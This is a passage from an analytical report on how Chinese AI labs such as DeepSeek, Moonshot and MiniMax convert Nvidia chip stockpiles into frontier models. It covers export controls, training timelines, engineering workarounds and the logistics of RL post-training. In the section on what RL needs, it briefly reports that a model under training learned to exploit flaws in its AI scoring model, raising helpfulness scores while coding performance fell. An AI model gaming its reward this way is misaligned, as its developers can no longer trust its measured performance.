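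The choice affects when outsiders notice the effects of the new chips. If the company begins a large run immediately, a much stronger model may appear in under four months. If it experiments first, outsiders may see little change for more than six months, then a larger jump.

OpenAI's recent models may be an example of such a delayed jump, although OpenAI was not short of chips the way Chinese companies are. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models, after pre-training, predicted text from the company's own code. Since early 2026, their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025.

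gw thinks that ordinary causes can explain most of this. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, while its researchers continued to find improvements and its stock of chips grew. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then do several larger runs in quick succession, perhaps with some overlap. gw calls this the explanation to beat rather than a proven one, and faster progress in algorithms could produce the same pattern. If gw is right, much of the improvement that became visible in 2026 came from work and chips that OpenAI had accumulated earlier.

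## How fast Chinese labs turned Nvidia stockpiles into frontier models

Chinese companies bought large numbers of Nvidia chips long before they could buy the H200, and their record gives some idea of how long it takes to turn new chips into frontier models. The best-documented case is DeepSeek's V3, which came out in December 2024, at least 14 months after the United States stopped sales of the chip used to train it. The training took less than two of those months.

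### What the companies could buy, and when

Some of these chips were full-strength products from before the October 2022 controls, and the others were slower versions that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls.

| Chip | When Chinese companies could legally buy it | Difference from the unrestricted chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | until October 2022 | none |
| A800 | November 2022 to October 2023 | links a third slower than the A100's |
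| H800 | March to October 2023 | links less than half as fast as the H100's |
| H20 | early 2024 to April 2025, and under license from mid-2025 | about a sixth of the H200's computing speed |

DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had one of the best-known stockpiles from before the controls. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer built in 2021. At the time, most deep learning models had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory, so the engineers chose a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into ordinary server slots. Their servers had 83% of the speed of Nvidia's standard ones for 60% of the price. When large language models arrived, the engineers added direct links between pairs of chips.

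The big internet companies also bought chips that complied with the controls. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. If the four had split the A800s equally, each could have trained a model with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilization. That is more than twice the compute DeepSeek V4 Pro needed almost three years later. The October 2023 rule then stopped Nvidia from delivering any A800s and H800s it had not yet shipped.

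Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024. They say most were H800s and H20s, but the H800 was already banned, so the large majority were probably H20s. A million H20s have about as much computing speed as 170,000 H200s. Their memory is much better than their speed, so they suit inference more than pre-training. Washington began to require licenses for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, after Nvidia's chief executive lobbied President Trump. Beijing then ordered a security review of the chip and asked companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

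### How long the models took

None of these companies has published the dates on which its chips arrived. But the H800 was on sale for only about seven months, which puts limits on the lag for any model trained on legally bought H800s:

| Model and developer | Release | Months since H800 sales began | Months since they ended | Use of H800s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 14 | 7 | disclosed |
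| Qwen2.5-72B, Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 | 11 | assumed |
| Hunyuan-Large, Tencent | November 2024 | 20 | 13 | assumed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 21 | 14 | disclosed |
| Doubao-1.5-pro, ByteDance | January 2025 | 22 | 15 | assumed |
| Kimi K2, Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 28 | 21 | disclosed |

The release dates and the sales period are documented, but the delivery dates are inferred from them. The three rows marked "assumed" are weaker still, because those companies also owned A100s and A800s. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* provides some support by examining the published parameters of Chinese models for traces of the chips used. The newest Alibaba and Tencent models it could analyze match Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H800, but the method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200.

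The true lags could be shorter than the table suggests if a company got chips after October 2023 from a reseller or a smuggler. Blablová and Rahman think smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips in 2024.

Weaker models came much sooner. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot all launched their first chatbots between April and October 2023, probably using chips they already had or rented. At the other extreme, DeepSeek released its first language models in November 2023, two to three years after High-Flyer's A100 cluster was built. Little of that time counts as absorption, because High-Flyer was not trying to build a large language model for most of it.

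### DeepSeek-V3's 57 days

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip time for each stage, which converts into days as follows:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Days on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | 54.2 |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | 2.4 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 |

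A later paper from the company, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), supports the pre-training figure. It reports that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, and at that speed 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days.

The whole run therefore accounts for 9 to 13% of the 14 to 21 months in the table of lags. DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, and the cluster's modest size helped. At Llama 3's failure rate, a run on 2,048 chips would be interrupted about once every 25 hours, so even a slow restart would waste little time.

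The total excludes earlier research and test runs. It also appears to exclude the training of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, although V3 learned some of its reasoning from R1 during post-training. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million is 2.788 million hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, so it leaves out the same work.

### Working around slow links

The H800 does AI training arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its links to the other chips in a server carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. This was a serious problem for V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its expert layers has 256 experts, and each token goes to eight of them, usually on several servers. DeepSeek's engineers found that exchanging this data took about as long as the computing itself, so doing one after the other would have made the run roughly twice as long.

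The engineers first gave up tensor parallelism, which depends on constant exchanges over those links. Each chip then had to store more of the model, so the engineers discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed.

They then wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe. Ordinary pipeline parallelism feeds text in only at the model's first layers. DualPipe feeds batches in from both ends, so a chip can compute on one batch while the data for another is in transit. Nearly all the communication then overlaps with computation, but the method requires storing two copies of the parameters. Moving the data also takes up 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores.

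The slow links also affected the model's design. DeepSeek spread the experts over eight servers and sent each token to at most four of those servers. The token's data crosses the network once for each server, and faster links inside the server pass it to the right chips. Without this limit, a token could need eight trips across the network, so the limit halves the worst-case traffic.

To make up for having few chips, DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. But an H800 keeps running totals of 8-bit products to only about 14 bits. In a test that added 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

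With all these changes, the chips reached 43.7% of their 16-bit peak, or 38.9% by a stricter count. Llama 3's training reached 41% on chips with full-speed links. The comparison favors DeepSeek, because 8-bit arithmetic should make it easier to reach a given share of the 16-bit peak. Even so, the H800's slow links lengthened training much less than their specifications would suggest. The amount of engineering time these changes took is unknown.

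### What took the rest of the time

Training took up two months of the 14-to-21-month lag. The labs could have spent the rest learning to train large models, or waiting for more chips or better methods.

Late deliveries are the least likely cause in DeepSeek's case. A run on 2,048 chips needs only 256 servers, which could arrive in a single shipment. Deliveries did limit the size of the run, though. According to Zhao and colleagues, the network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but "policy and regulatory constraints" left DeepSeek with just over 2,000. The internet companies may have waited longer for chips, since their orders extended into 2024 and the October 2023 rule cut those orders off partway. They also had many other uses for the chips that arrived.

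Inexperience probably mattered more. High-Flyer's engineers knew how to run a large cluster, but not how to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* cites the chairman of a US House committee on China, who says Nvidia gave DeepSeek extensive technical help with V3. A shortage of chips also slows learning. In the transcript of DeepSeek's investor meeting that leaked in July 2026, Liang Wenfeng reportedly says that Chinese companies lag in talent mainly because their researchers run fewer experiments. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site that published the transcript, warns that neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed it.

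DeepSeek took longer between releases as it gained experience, so inexperience probably isn't the whole explanation. It released V3 about seven months after V2 but took 16 months to release V4. Some of that extra time probably went into other projects, including R1 and the failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips.

The strongest evidence points to the development of better methods. DeepSeek tested V3's main techniques on earlier or smaller models. V3's memory-saving attention mechanism and its type of expert layer had both already appeared in V2. The larger of the two 8-bit trials used a 230-billion-parameter model similar to V2. Training it on about a trillion tokens in each number format would take

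2 × 10¹² tokens × 155 × 10⁹ operations per token ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

or about 9% of the compute for V3 itself, to check a single technique.

The spending figures for OpenAI and MiniMax allow a rough estimate of the total compute behind V3. If V3's final run also took between 9.6% and 22.6% of the project's compute, the whole project needed 12 to 29 million H800-hours. That would take 8 to 19 months on 2,048 chips, which is close to the observed lag. DeepSeek also had its A100s, with a combined peak speed equal to that of about 3,200 H800s. Adding them would reduce the time to between three and eight months if they were used for nothing else.

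Those A100s had about one and a half times the total speed of the H800 cluster, but DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800s, probably because their network was faster. Each A100 server had one network card running at 200 gigabits per second, while each H800 server had eight running at 400, or 16 times the capacity. The A100 also has less memory and can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. An older stockpile can therefore be valuable for experiments but a poor choice for the main training run.

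Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on H800s that it probably had for well over a year. K2's design closely follows that of DeepSeek's V3, and Moonshot released K2 less than seven months after DeepSeek published the V3 design. Moonshot had trained models before, but the timing suggests that a good design can matter more than when the chips arrive.

Better methods are hard to separate from experience, because DeepSeek developed most of its methods by training models. Both took chip time, so the H800s weren't idle while the company waited for progress elsewhere. This demand for chip time also helps explain why the final run lasted only 57 days. By the earlier rule for a fixed stock of chips, a run that short achieves about 39% of what a run of the best length, 11 months, would. DeepSeek evidently thought the chips were more useful for other work.

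### A strong model from a small run

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so its pre-training compute was about

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 used about a 150th of the training compute estimated for Grok 4, which came out seven months later. Meta's Llama 3 405B, released five months before V3, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 11 times as much as V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds a similar ratio in chip time, with 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 and 2.788 million H800-hours for V3, and rates V3's performance as equal or better.

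Most of the saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 needs about 250 billion operations per training token, while Llama 3 405B needs 2,448 billion because it uses all its parameters for every token. Better data and training methods had to make up for the reduced computation.

DeepSeek could not have matched the largest American runs even if it had wanted to:

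| Target | Time on V3's 2,048 chips at the same speed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 months |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | over 22 years |

If DeepSeek had filled its network with 16,384 H800s and trained for the same 54 days, it would have reached about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still a nineteenth of the estimate for Grok 4. Liang has said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

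Efficient methods don't remove that disadvantage for long. As Epoch AI points out, a lab with ten times the compute can adopt the same methods and keep its tenfold advantage. DeepSeek made this especially easy by publishing its methods. V3 shows that a small stock of chips can produce a model close to the best of its time. It is poor evidence about how soon a large stock will produce a frontier-scale run, because no Chinese lab is known to have had enough chips in one place to try.

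### DeepSeek-V4 and the move to Blackwell

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Before the release, an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that the company had trained the model in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which the United States does not allow Chinese companies to buy. Reuters could not find out how the official knew.

Unemployment Labs published technical evidence in November. At the start of training, software fills a new model with random numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of these numbers survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of settings for ones that would reproduce those traces. The best match expected by chance should be about 8 standard deviations. Six recent Chinese models, including both versions of V4, matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips at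 49 or more. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had named it.

A match identifies the kind of chip on which a developer created the model's starting values. The developer very likely used the same kind for training, but the analysis can't prove that or show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Specially configured AMD chips could leave the same pattern. Unemployment Labs ruled them out for the smaller V4 model and considers them very unlikely for the other five.

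Other details are consistent with this account. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek removed V3's limit on how many servers a token could visit, which would make sense on hardware with faster links, although DeepSeek also redesigned how it divides the work. DeepSeek can't have pre-trained V4 on Huawei's newest training chips. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang expects the first deliveries in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, at least five months after the V4 preview.

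Several other Chinese developers changed to Blackwell at about the same time:

| Developer | Last known model started on Hopper | First main model started on Blackwell | Estimated Blackwell chips in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Pro, April 2026 | 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | 500–600 |
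| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | 1,100–1,650 |

The estimates assume runs of two to three months at 35% utilization and are very rough. The range for V4-Pro, for example, is 750 to 6,000 chips.

The dates suggest that these companies turned Blackwell chips into models faster than DeepSeek did with its H800s. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell in volume around the start of 2025, so V4's lag can't have been much more than 15 months. It was probably shorter, since DeepSeek reportedly spent part of early 2025 trying to train on Huawei chips. If DeepSeek turned to Blackwell only after that attempt, the lag was under a year. The lag can't have been much less than three months, because the training run took about two months and post-training came afterwards.

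MiniMax and Ant each released a Blackwell model two months after a Hopper one, so they must have been preparing the newer chips while they finished models on the older ones. A small part of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which came out six weeks before K3, also matches Blackwell, although the rest dates from the company's Hopper period. Moonshot seems to have used its new chips for a small job before K3 was ready. A company with working code for one Nvidia generation can apparently move to the next without a long gap between releases.

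Some of these companies may have saved more time by using chips that someone else had already installed. The US government says that Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). American officials also feared that Chinese companies had been buying Blackwells through subsidiaries abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). The Commerce Department tried to close that route with its guidance of 31 May.

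Better chips have not brought these companies to frontier scale. V4-Pro used about three times as much compute as V3 did 16 months earlier. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, they would have grown more than eightfold in that time. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that K3's pre-training used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a twentieth of Grok 4's total, assuming Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did for LongCat-2.0.

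How far behind this leaves DeepSeek depends on the measure. *DeepSeek-V4* puts its model three to six months behind the best American models on reasoning tests. Liang is more pessimistic in the leaked transcript, dated 20 May. iFeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) summarizes him as saying that DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Hopper chips and is 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of the compute.

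These runs are small enough that a single batch of 10,000 of the H200s in Hong Kong is enough for one like V4-Pro's. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can also reuse their existing Nvidia code. With a tested training recipe and a site that has power, any of them could probably release a model of V4-Pro's size well within a year of receiving such a batch, rather than the 14 to 21 months V3 took.

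## Reinforcement learning as a quicker use for new chips

A company that gets a batch of H200s can use them to improve a model it already has through RL post-training, without pre-training a new one. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 this way from V3's pre-trained parameters. The RL took under 12 days on 512 chips, a quarter of the number used to train V3, and R1 came out in January 2025, a month after V3.

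### One cycle of RL

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at math. The software gives the model the same problem 16 times, and each time the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. Each attempt is called a rollout. A checker compares each answer with the known solution and scores the attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a programming problem, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests.

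The software then compares each score with the average for that problem:

advantage = score − average score of the group

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. A separate group of chips, the trainer, adjusts the parameters to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It sends the new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next cycle begins. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

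The American startup Prime Intellect has published an unusually detailed account of such a run. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) report that each cycle used 256 problems and 4,096 rollouts of up to 65,536 tokens, and took about 25 minutes on 480 H200s.

### Why rollouts take most of the compute

Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a third as many as training on it. Generation still needs more chips than training, mainly because a model writes one token at a time. For each new token, the chips read the model's active parameters from memory again, and their arithmetic units are idle for much of that time. During training, the whole text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. Generation also needs more chips because developers discard many rollouts, including those for problems that the model always or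 never solves.

Several developers have published figures for this split. Prime Intellect gives them for INTELLECT-3 and for an earlier model, which Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe in *INTELLECT-2*. The American company Reflection gives figures for a much larger run in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives them for a small one.

| Model | Basis of comparison | Share for rollouts |
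|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | arithmetic operations | about 80% |
| INTELLECT-3 | number of chips | 73% |
| Beam | number of chips | 82% |
| CantoneseLLM v2, main RL stage | time per step | 81–87% |

The split between training and generation depends on the task. In a short first stage for the larger of the two CantoneseLLM models, training took 41% of the time and generation took 23%.

Each group of chips that holds a copy of the model can generate rollouts without communicating with the other groups. If one group fails, the run loses only a few rollouts. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on its model of the same name, describes a system that regularly checks whether each rollout server is responding and continues without those that aren't.

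### Rollouts from scattered chips

Prime Intellect tested how far apart the chips could be by training INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, over two weeks. The trainer ran on a central cluster, while volunteers around the world generated the rollouts on whatever suitable GPUs they had. Volunteers could join or leave at any time. Because Prime Intellect couldn't trust them to run the right model, its software checked samples of their work, usually within a minute.

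Sending the 62 gigabytes of new parameters to everyone took about 14 minutes per update at 590 megabits per second, a speed that a good home connection can reach. The rollouts coming back were much smaller, since the text of 4,096 attempts of 10,000 tokens each takes up about 160 megabytes.

A larger model needs a faster link, but not an extraordinary one. V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Sending them to another site once per 25-minute step would require

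671 × 8 gigabits ÷ 1,500 s ≈ 3.6 gigabits per second

compared with about 700 gigabits per second to split Llama 3's pre-training between two sites.

RL therefore suits many of the chips that are hard to use for pre-training. China's underused local centers could generate rollouts if they have enough memory for a copy of the model, and their distance from users would matter little. Companies' H20s could do the same work. Ascend chips could also generate rollouts while H200s handle the training, a split that would fit Beijing's guidance on dividing training from inference.

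INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that the method is feasible than that it improves models. Training raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a math competition, from 76.6% to 78.8%, but slightly lowered its score on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues think the model improved little mainly because the one they started from, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, had already had extensive RL.

### Learning from outdated attempts

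In the simplest RL system, the chips generating rollouts stop while the trainer updates the model, and the trainer waits for the last rollout to finish, so a few long rollouts can delay the whole system. The larger CantoneseLLM model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the time.

Asynchronous RL removes this waiting. The chips keep generating rollouts with the old parameters while the trainer works, and load the new ones when they are ready. In the longer of INTELLECT-2's two main experiments, enough checked rollouts arrived about 43 minutes after the trainer began sending out an update. The trainer took 21 minutes per step, so it stayed busy by using rollouts from a version of the model about two steps old.

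The drawback is that an outdated rollout shows what an earlier version of the model would do. It may penalize a mistake that the current version no longer makes. The software corrects for this by comparing how likely each version is to produce each token:

ratio = probability under the current version ÷ probability under the version that wrote it

A token with a ratio of 2 counts double. INTELLECT-3's software ignores tokens with ratios below 0.5 or above 5, because a few extreme values could distort the update.

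With this kind of correction, moderate delays do little harm. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that rollouts up to four steps old worked as well as fresh ones. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared several limits on how far ahead the trainer could run and got the best results with a limit of eight steps.

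INTELLECT-3's system also updates the parameters on the generating chips in the middle of a rollout, so several versions of the model may write one rollout. It discards any rollout that involves more than eight versions. Senghaas and colleagues report that each step took more than twice as long without these mid-rollout updates. The choice of algorithm also matters, since rewards collapsed when they tried a method called GSPO with delays of up to eight steps.

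Even without any delay, the trainer and the generating chips can assign different probabilities to the same token with the same parameters, because they run different software. Senghaas and colleagues warn that this mismatch can crash a run after several days. Khatri and colleagues reduced it by using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, which raised their method's projected maximum success rate from 52% to 61%.

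Using Nvidia chips for training and Huawei chips for rollouts would probably make this mismatch worse, since chips from different makers round numbers differently. Prime Intellect avoided part of the problem in INTELLECT-2 by recalculating the probabilities on its own training cluster. A company that mixes chips this way would need similar precautions and some trial runs.

### How large RL runs have become

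*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the chip time for each part of the project. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned reasoning through RL alone. The company then used R1-Zero's attempts to prepare better training examples before training R1.

| Stage | Time on 512 H800s | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing examples | — | 5,000 | $10,000 |
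| R1 | 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | — | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total is about 5% of V3's chip time. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for the base model. The smaller figure also leaves out earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on its older A100s.

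R1 did far better than V3 on problems with answers that are easy to check:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (share of human competitors beaten) | 58.7% | 96.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

These differences don't isolate the effect of RL, because R1 also learned from about 800,000 written examples and V3 had already learned some of its reasoning from R1 models. DeepSeek attributes the small gain in software engineering to a lack of RL tasks in that area.

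xAI moved to a much larger scale within months. It said it used ten times as much compute for RL on Grok 4 as on Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. The work ran on the 200,000 GPUs of Colossus "at pretraining scale", as Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* puts it. xAI also said that better software and algorithms had made training six times as efficient.

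If "pretraining scale" means that RL took half of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 200,000 H100s would have needed 42 days for the RL at 35% utilization. Generation usually runs at lower utilization, and at 10% the RL would have taken nearly five months, about the time between the cluster's expansion and Grok 4's release. The real split is unknown. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that xAI gave only broad outlines of the model's training at launch.

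INTELLECT-3 is closer to what a smaller company could do. Prime Intellect started from a 106-billion-parameter base model that Z.ai had pre-trained and released. It then used 512 H200s for two months of fine-tuning, RL and many test runs. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on AIME 2024 and 69.3% on a set of programming problems, compared with 84.6% and 61.5% for Z.ai's finished version. Some of the improvement probably came from fine-tuning on reasoning text generated by R1. A batch of 10,000 H200s like those ByteDance and Tencent received is about 20 times the size of Prime Intellect's cluster.

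Reflection's RL run for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks and produced over 100 million rollouts. That is about 7 million chip-hours if all the chips ran throughout. If each GB300 counts as 2.5 H800s, the run had about 120 times the computing capacity of R1's and came less than two years later.

RL also took a much larger share of chip time for Beam than for R1. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token, and Reflection pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same 10,500 chips could do that in a little over four days at 35% utilization. By this rough estimate, Beam's RL used more than six times as much chip time as its pre-training, while R1's RL used about a twentieth as much as its pre-training.

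Comparable figures for the leading Chinese models of 2026 are hard to find, though *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a simple RL method also worked on a trillion-parameter base model.

### Whether the gains flatten

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying how a model's success rate rises with RL compute. They found that it follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*mid ÷ *C*)^*B*)

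Here *R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling that the rate approaches, *C* is the compute used so far, and *C*mid is the amount that produces half of the possible gain. *B* determines how steep the curve is. With *B* = 2, close to what the researchers measured for their own method, the curve gives:

| Compute, as a multiple of *C*mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
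| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98% |

A developer at the top of the table gets a lot from doubling its compute, and one near the bottom gets almost nothing.

To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. A developer can therefore use a small run to estimate whether a larger one is worthwhile. The developer needs to project the whole curve, because some methods that led at small scale leveled off at lower performance.

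The ceiling applies only to one model, one method and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues raised it by using a larger model, allowing longer attempts and putting more problems in each batch. Harder or more varied problems may also raise it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes nearly all of the model's post-training gains to larger and more varied sets of automatically checked tasks, with no new training algorithm.

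Other evidence on flattening is mixed. *DeepSearch* (2025) found that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer brought only marginal gains. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when its run ended, and Reflection saw no sign of a plateau for Beam. These results are compatible, because a large model trained on many kinds of task can have much more room to improve than a small one trained for weeks on the same math problems. But neither Prime Intellect nor Reflection has shown how much more its model could improve.

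*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked at how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to 28% for those with 680 million. If the trend continues, a developer with more chips should put a larger share of its compute into RL. But frontier models are about a thousand times as big as the models in the study, so the trend may not extend that far.

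### What RL needs besides chips

RL works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 rollouts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one, and the model learns nothing from the other 98.4% of groups. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, 81% of groups contain a correct one. A better base model therefore makes RL compute more productive. In the scaling study, a large mixture-of-experts model used a sixth of the RL compute to surpass the 8-billion-parameter model's final result.

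A large cluster also uses up tasks quickly. INTELLECT-3's main collections contained about 70,700 problems in math, programming, science and logic. At 256 problems per step, the run could go through all of them in less than five days. A cluster of 10,000 H200s working at the same efficiency would get through them in under six hours. Developers can repeat problems, but those the model has mastered are no longer useful.

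New tasks need reliable checkers. A math checker may reject a correct answer because of an unexpected format, so Prime Intellect had a second AI model review the rejections. For tasks like writing, developers often use an AI model to score the attempts, and the model they are training may learn to exploit the scoring model's flaws. DeepSeek saw this while developing R1, when the score for helpfulness kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

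Programming tasks also need somewhere to run the code safely. INTELLECT-3 used more than 4,000 isolated environments, called sandboxes, at once, each with the right software installed. These run on ordinary processors, which a company must also buy or rent. It can build the sandboxes and tasks before its AI chips arrive.

More chips can run more attempts at once but can't make one long attempt much faster, because each token depends on the ones before it. Tasks that use other software take longer still. *T1* (2026), a report on training a model to work in a computer terminal, lists steps lasting about an hour among its main difficulties. If rollouts can be at most *k* steps old, the shortest possible run is roughly

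number of steps × length of the longest attempts ÷ *k*

For a run of 1,000 steps, that gives:

| Longest attempts | If every step waits for them | If rollouts can be eight steps old |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 days | 1 day |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 5 days |
| 8 hours | 333 days | 42 days |

A developer can shorten the run by cutting off the slowest attempts, but the model then gets less practice at the longest tasks.

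The trainer still needs fast links between its chips. INTELLECT-3's trainer had 128 H200s on a fast InfiniBand network, and Beam's had up to 1,920 GB300s. A company without a large hall could put a trainer of this size in a small one and generate the rollouts elsewhere.

RL runs can also fail. CantoneseLLM's main RL stage used 1,697 chip-hours for the successful runs and another 775 for failed attempts. A company should expect to need more than one try with a method it has never used at scale.

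### Two timelines for 10,000 H200s

Suppose a Chinese company receives 10,000 H200s and already has a good base model, a large collection of tasks and working RL software. The first 2,500 chips are running after 30 days, and the number then rises steadily to 10,000 at 90 days.

The company wants an RL campaign equal to four weeks on the full cluster, or about 6.7 million chip-hours, which is about 45 times as many as R1 took. The campaign can begin on the first 2,500 chips and add servers as technicians finish them. A new 90-day pre-training run would normally start when the whole cluster is ready, and the new model would then need its own RL campaign. Each plan includes two weeks for final tests before release.

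| Milestone | RL on the existing model | New pre-training run, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Main training starts | day 30 | day 90 |
| Pre-training ends | — | day 180 |
| RL ends | day 80 | day 208 |
| Release | day 94 | day 222 |

The RL plan finishes more than four months earlier, and its main training ends before the last chips are running. If the company could also begin pre-training on day 30 and add chips along the way, the new model would come out around day 185, still three months after the RL plan finishes. A smaller pre-training run, the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, would take about 32 days on the full cluster and, if started on day 90, would lead to a release around day 164. On rented chips that were already running, RL alone would take six weeks, and the plan with 90 days of pre-training would take about 19 weeks.

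RL also produces usable models before the run ends. Prime Intellect tested INTELLECT-3 every 15 steps, or about every six hours. A company under pressure to release a model could stop early and use its best checkpoint, whereas a pre-training run usually has to finish before the model is at its best.

The 90-day pre-training run would use about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times V4 Pro's total. The stronger base model should be able to reach higher performance, and the company could reuse its tasks and RL software. Competition for chips between the two plans is also limited, because the RL campaign would use them mostly between days 30 and 80, before the full cluster is ready for pre-training. The company would have to leave some chips free for trial runs, but it could release an improved version of its old model in about three months and the new one four months after that.

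The early release would be most impressive from a company that has done little RL on a strong base model. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent may already have made the easiest gains with the Nvidia chips they own or rent. If so, repeating the same tasks on H200s would add little, and the companies would need harder tasks or a better base model to get much from the new chips.

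## Chips licensed to the Gulf states

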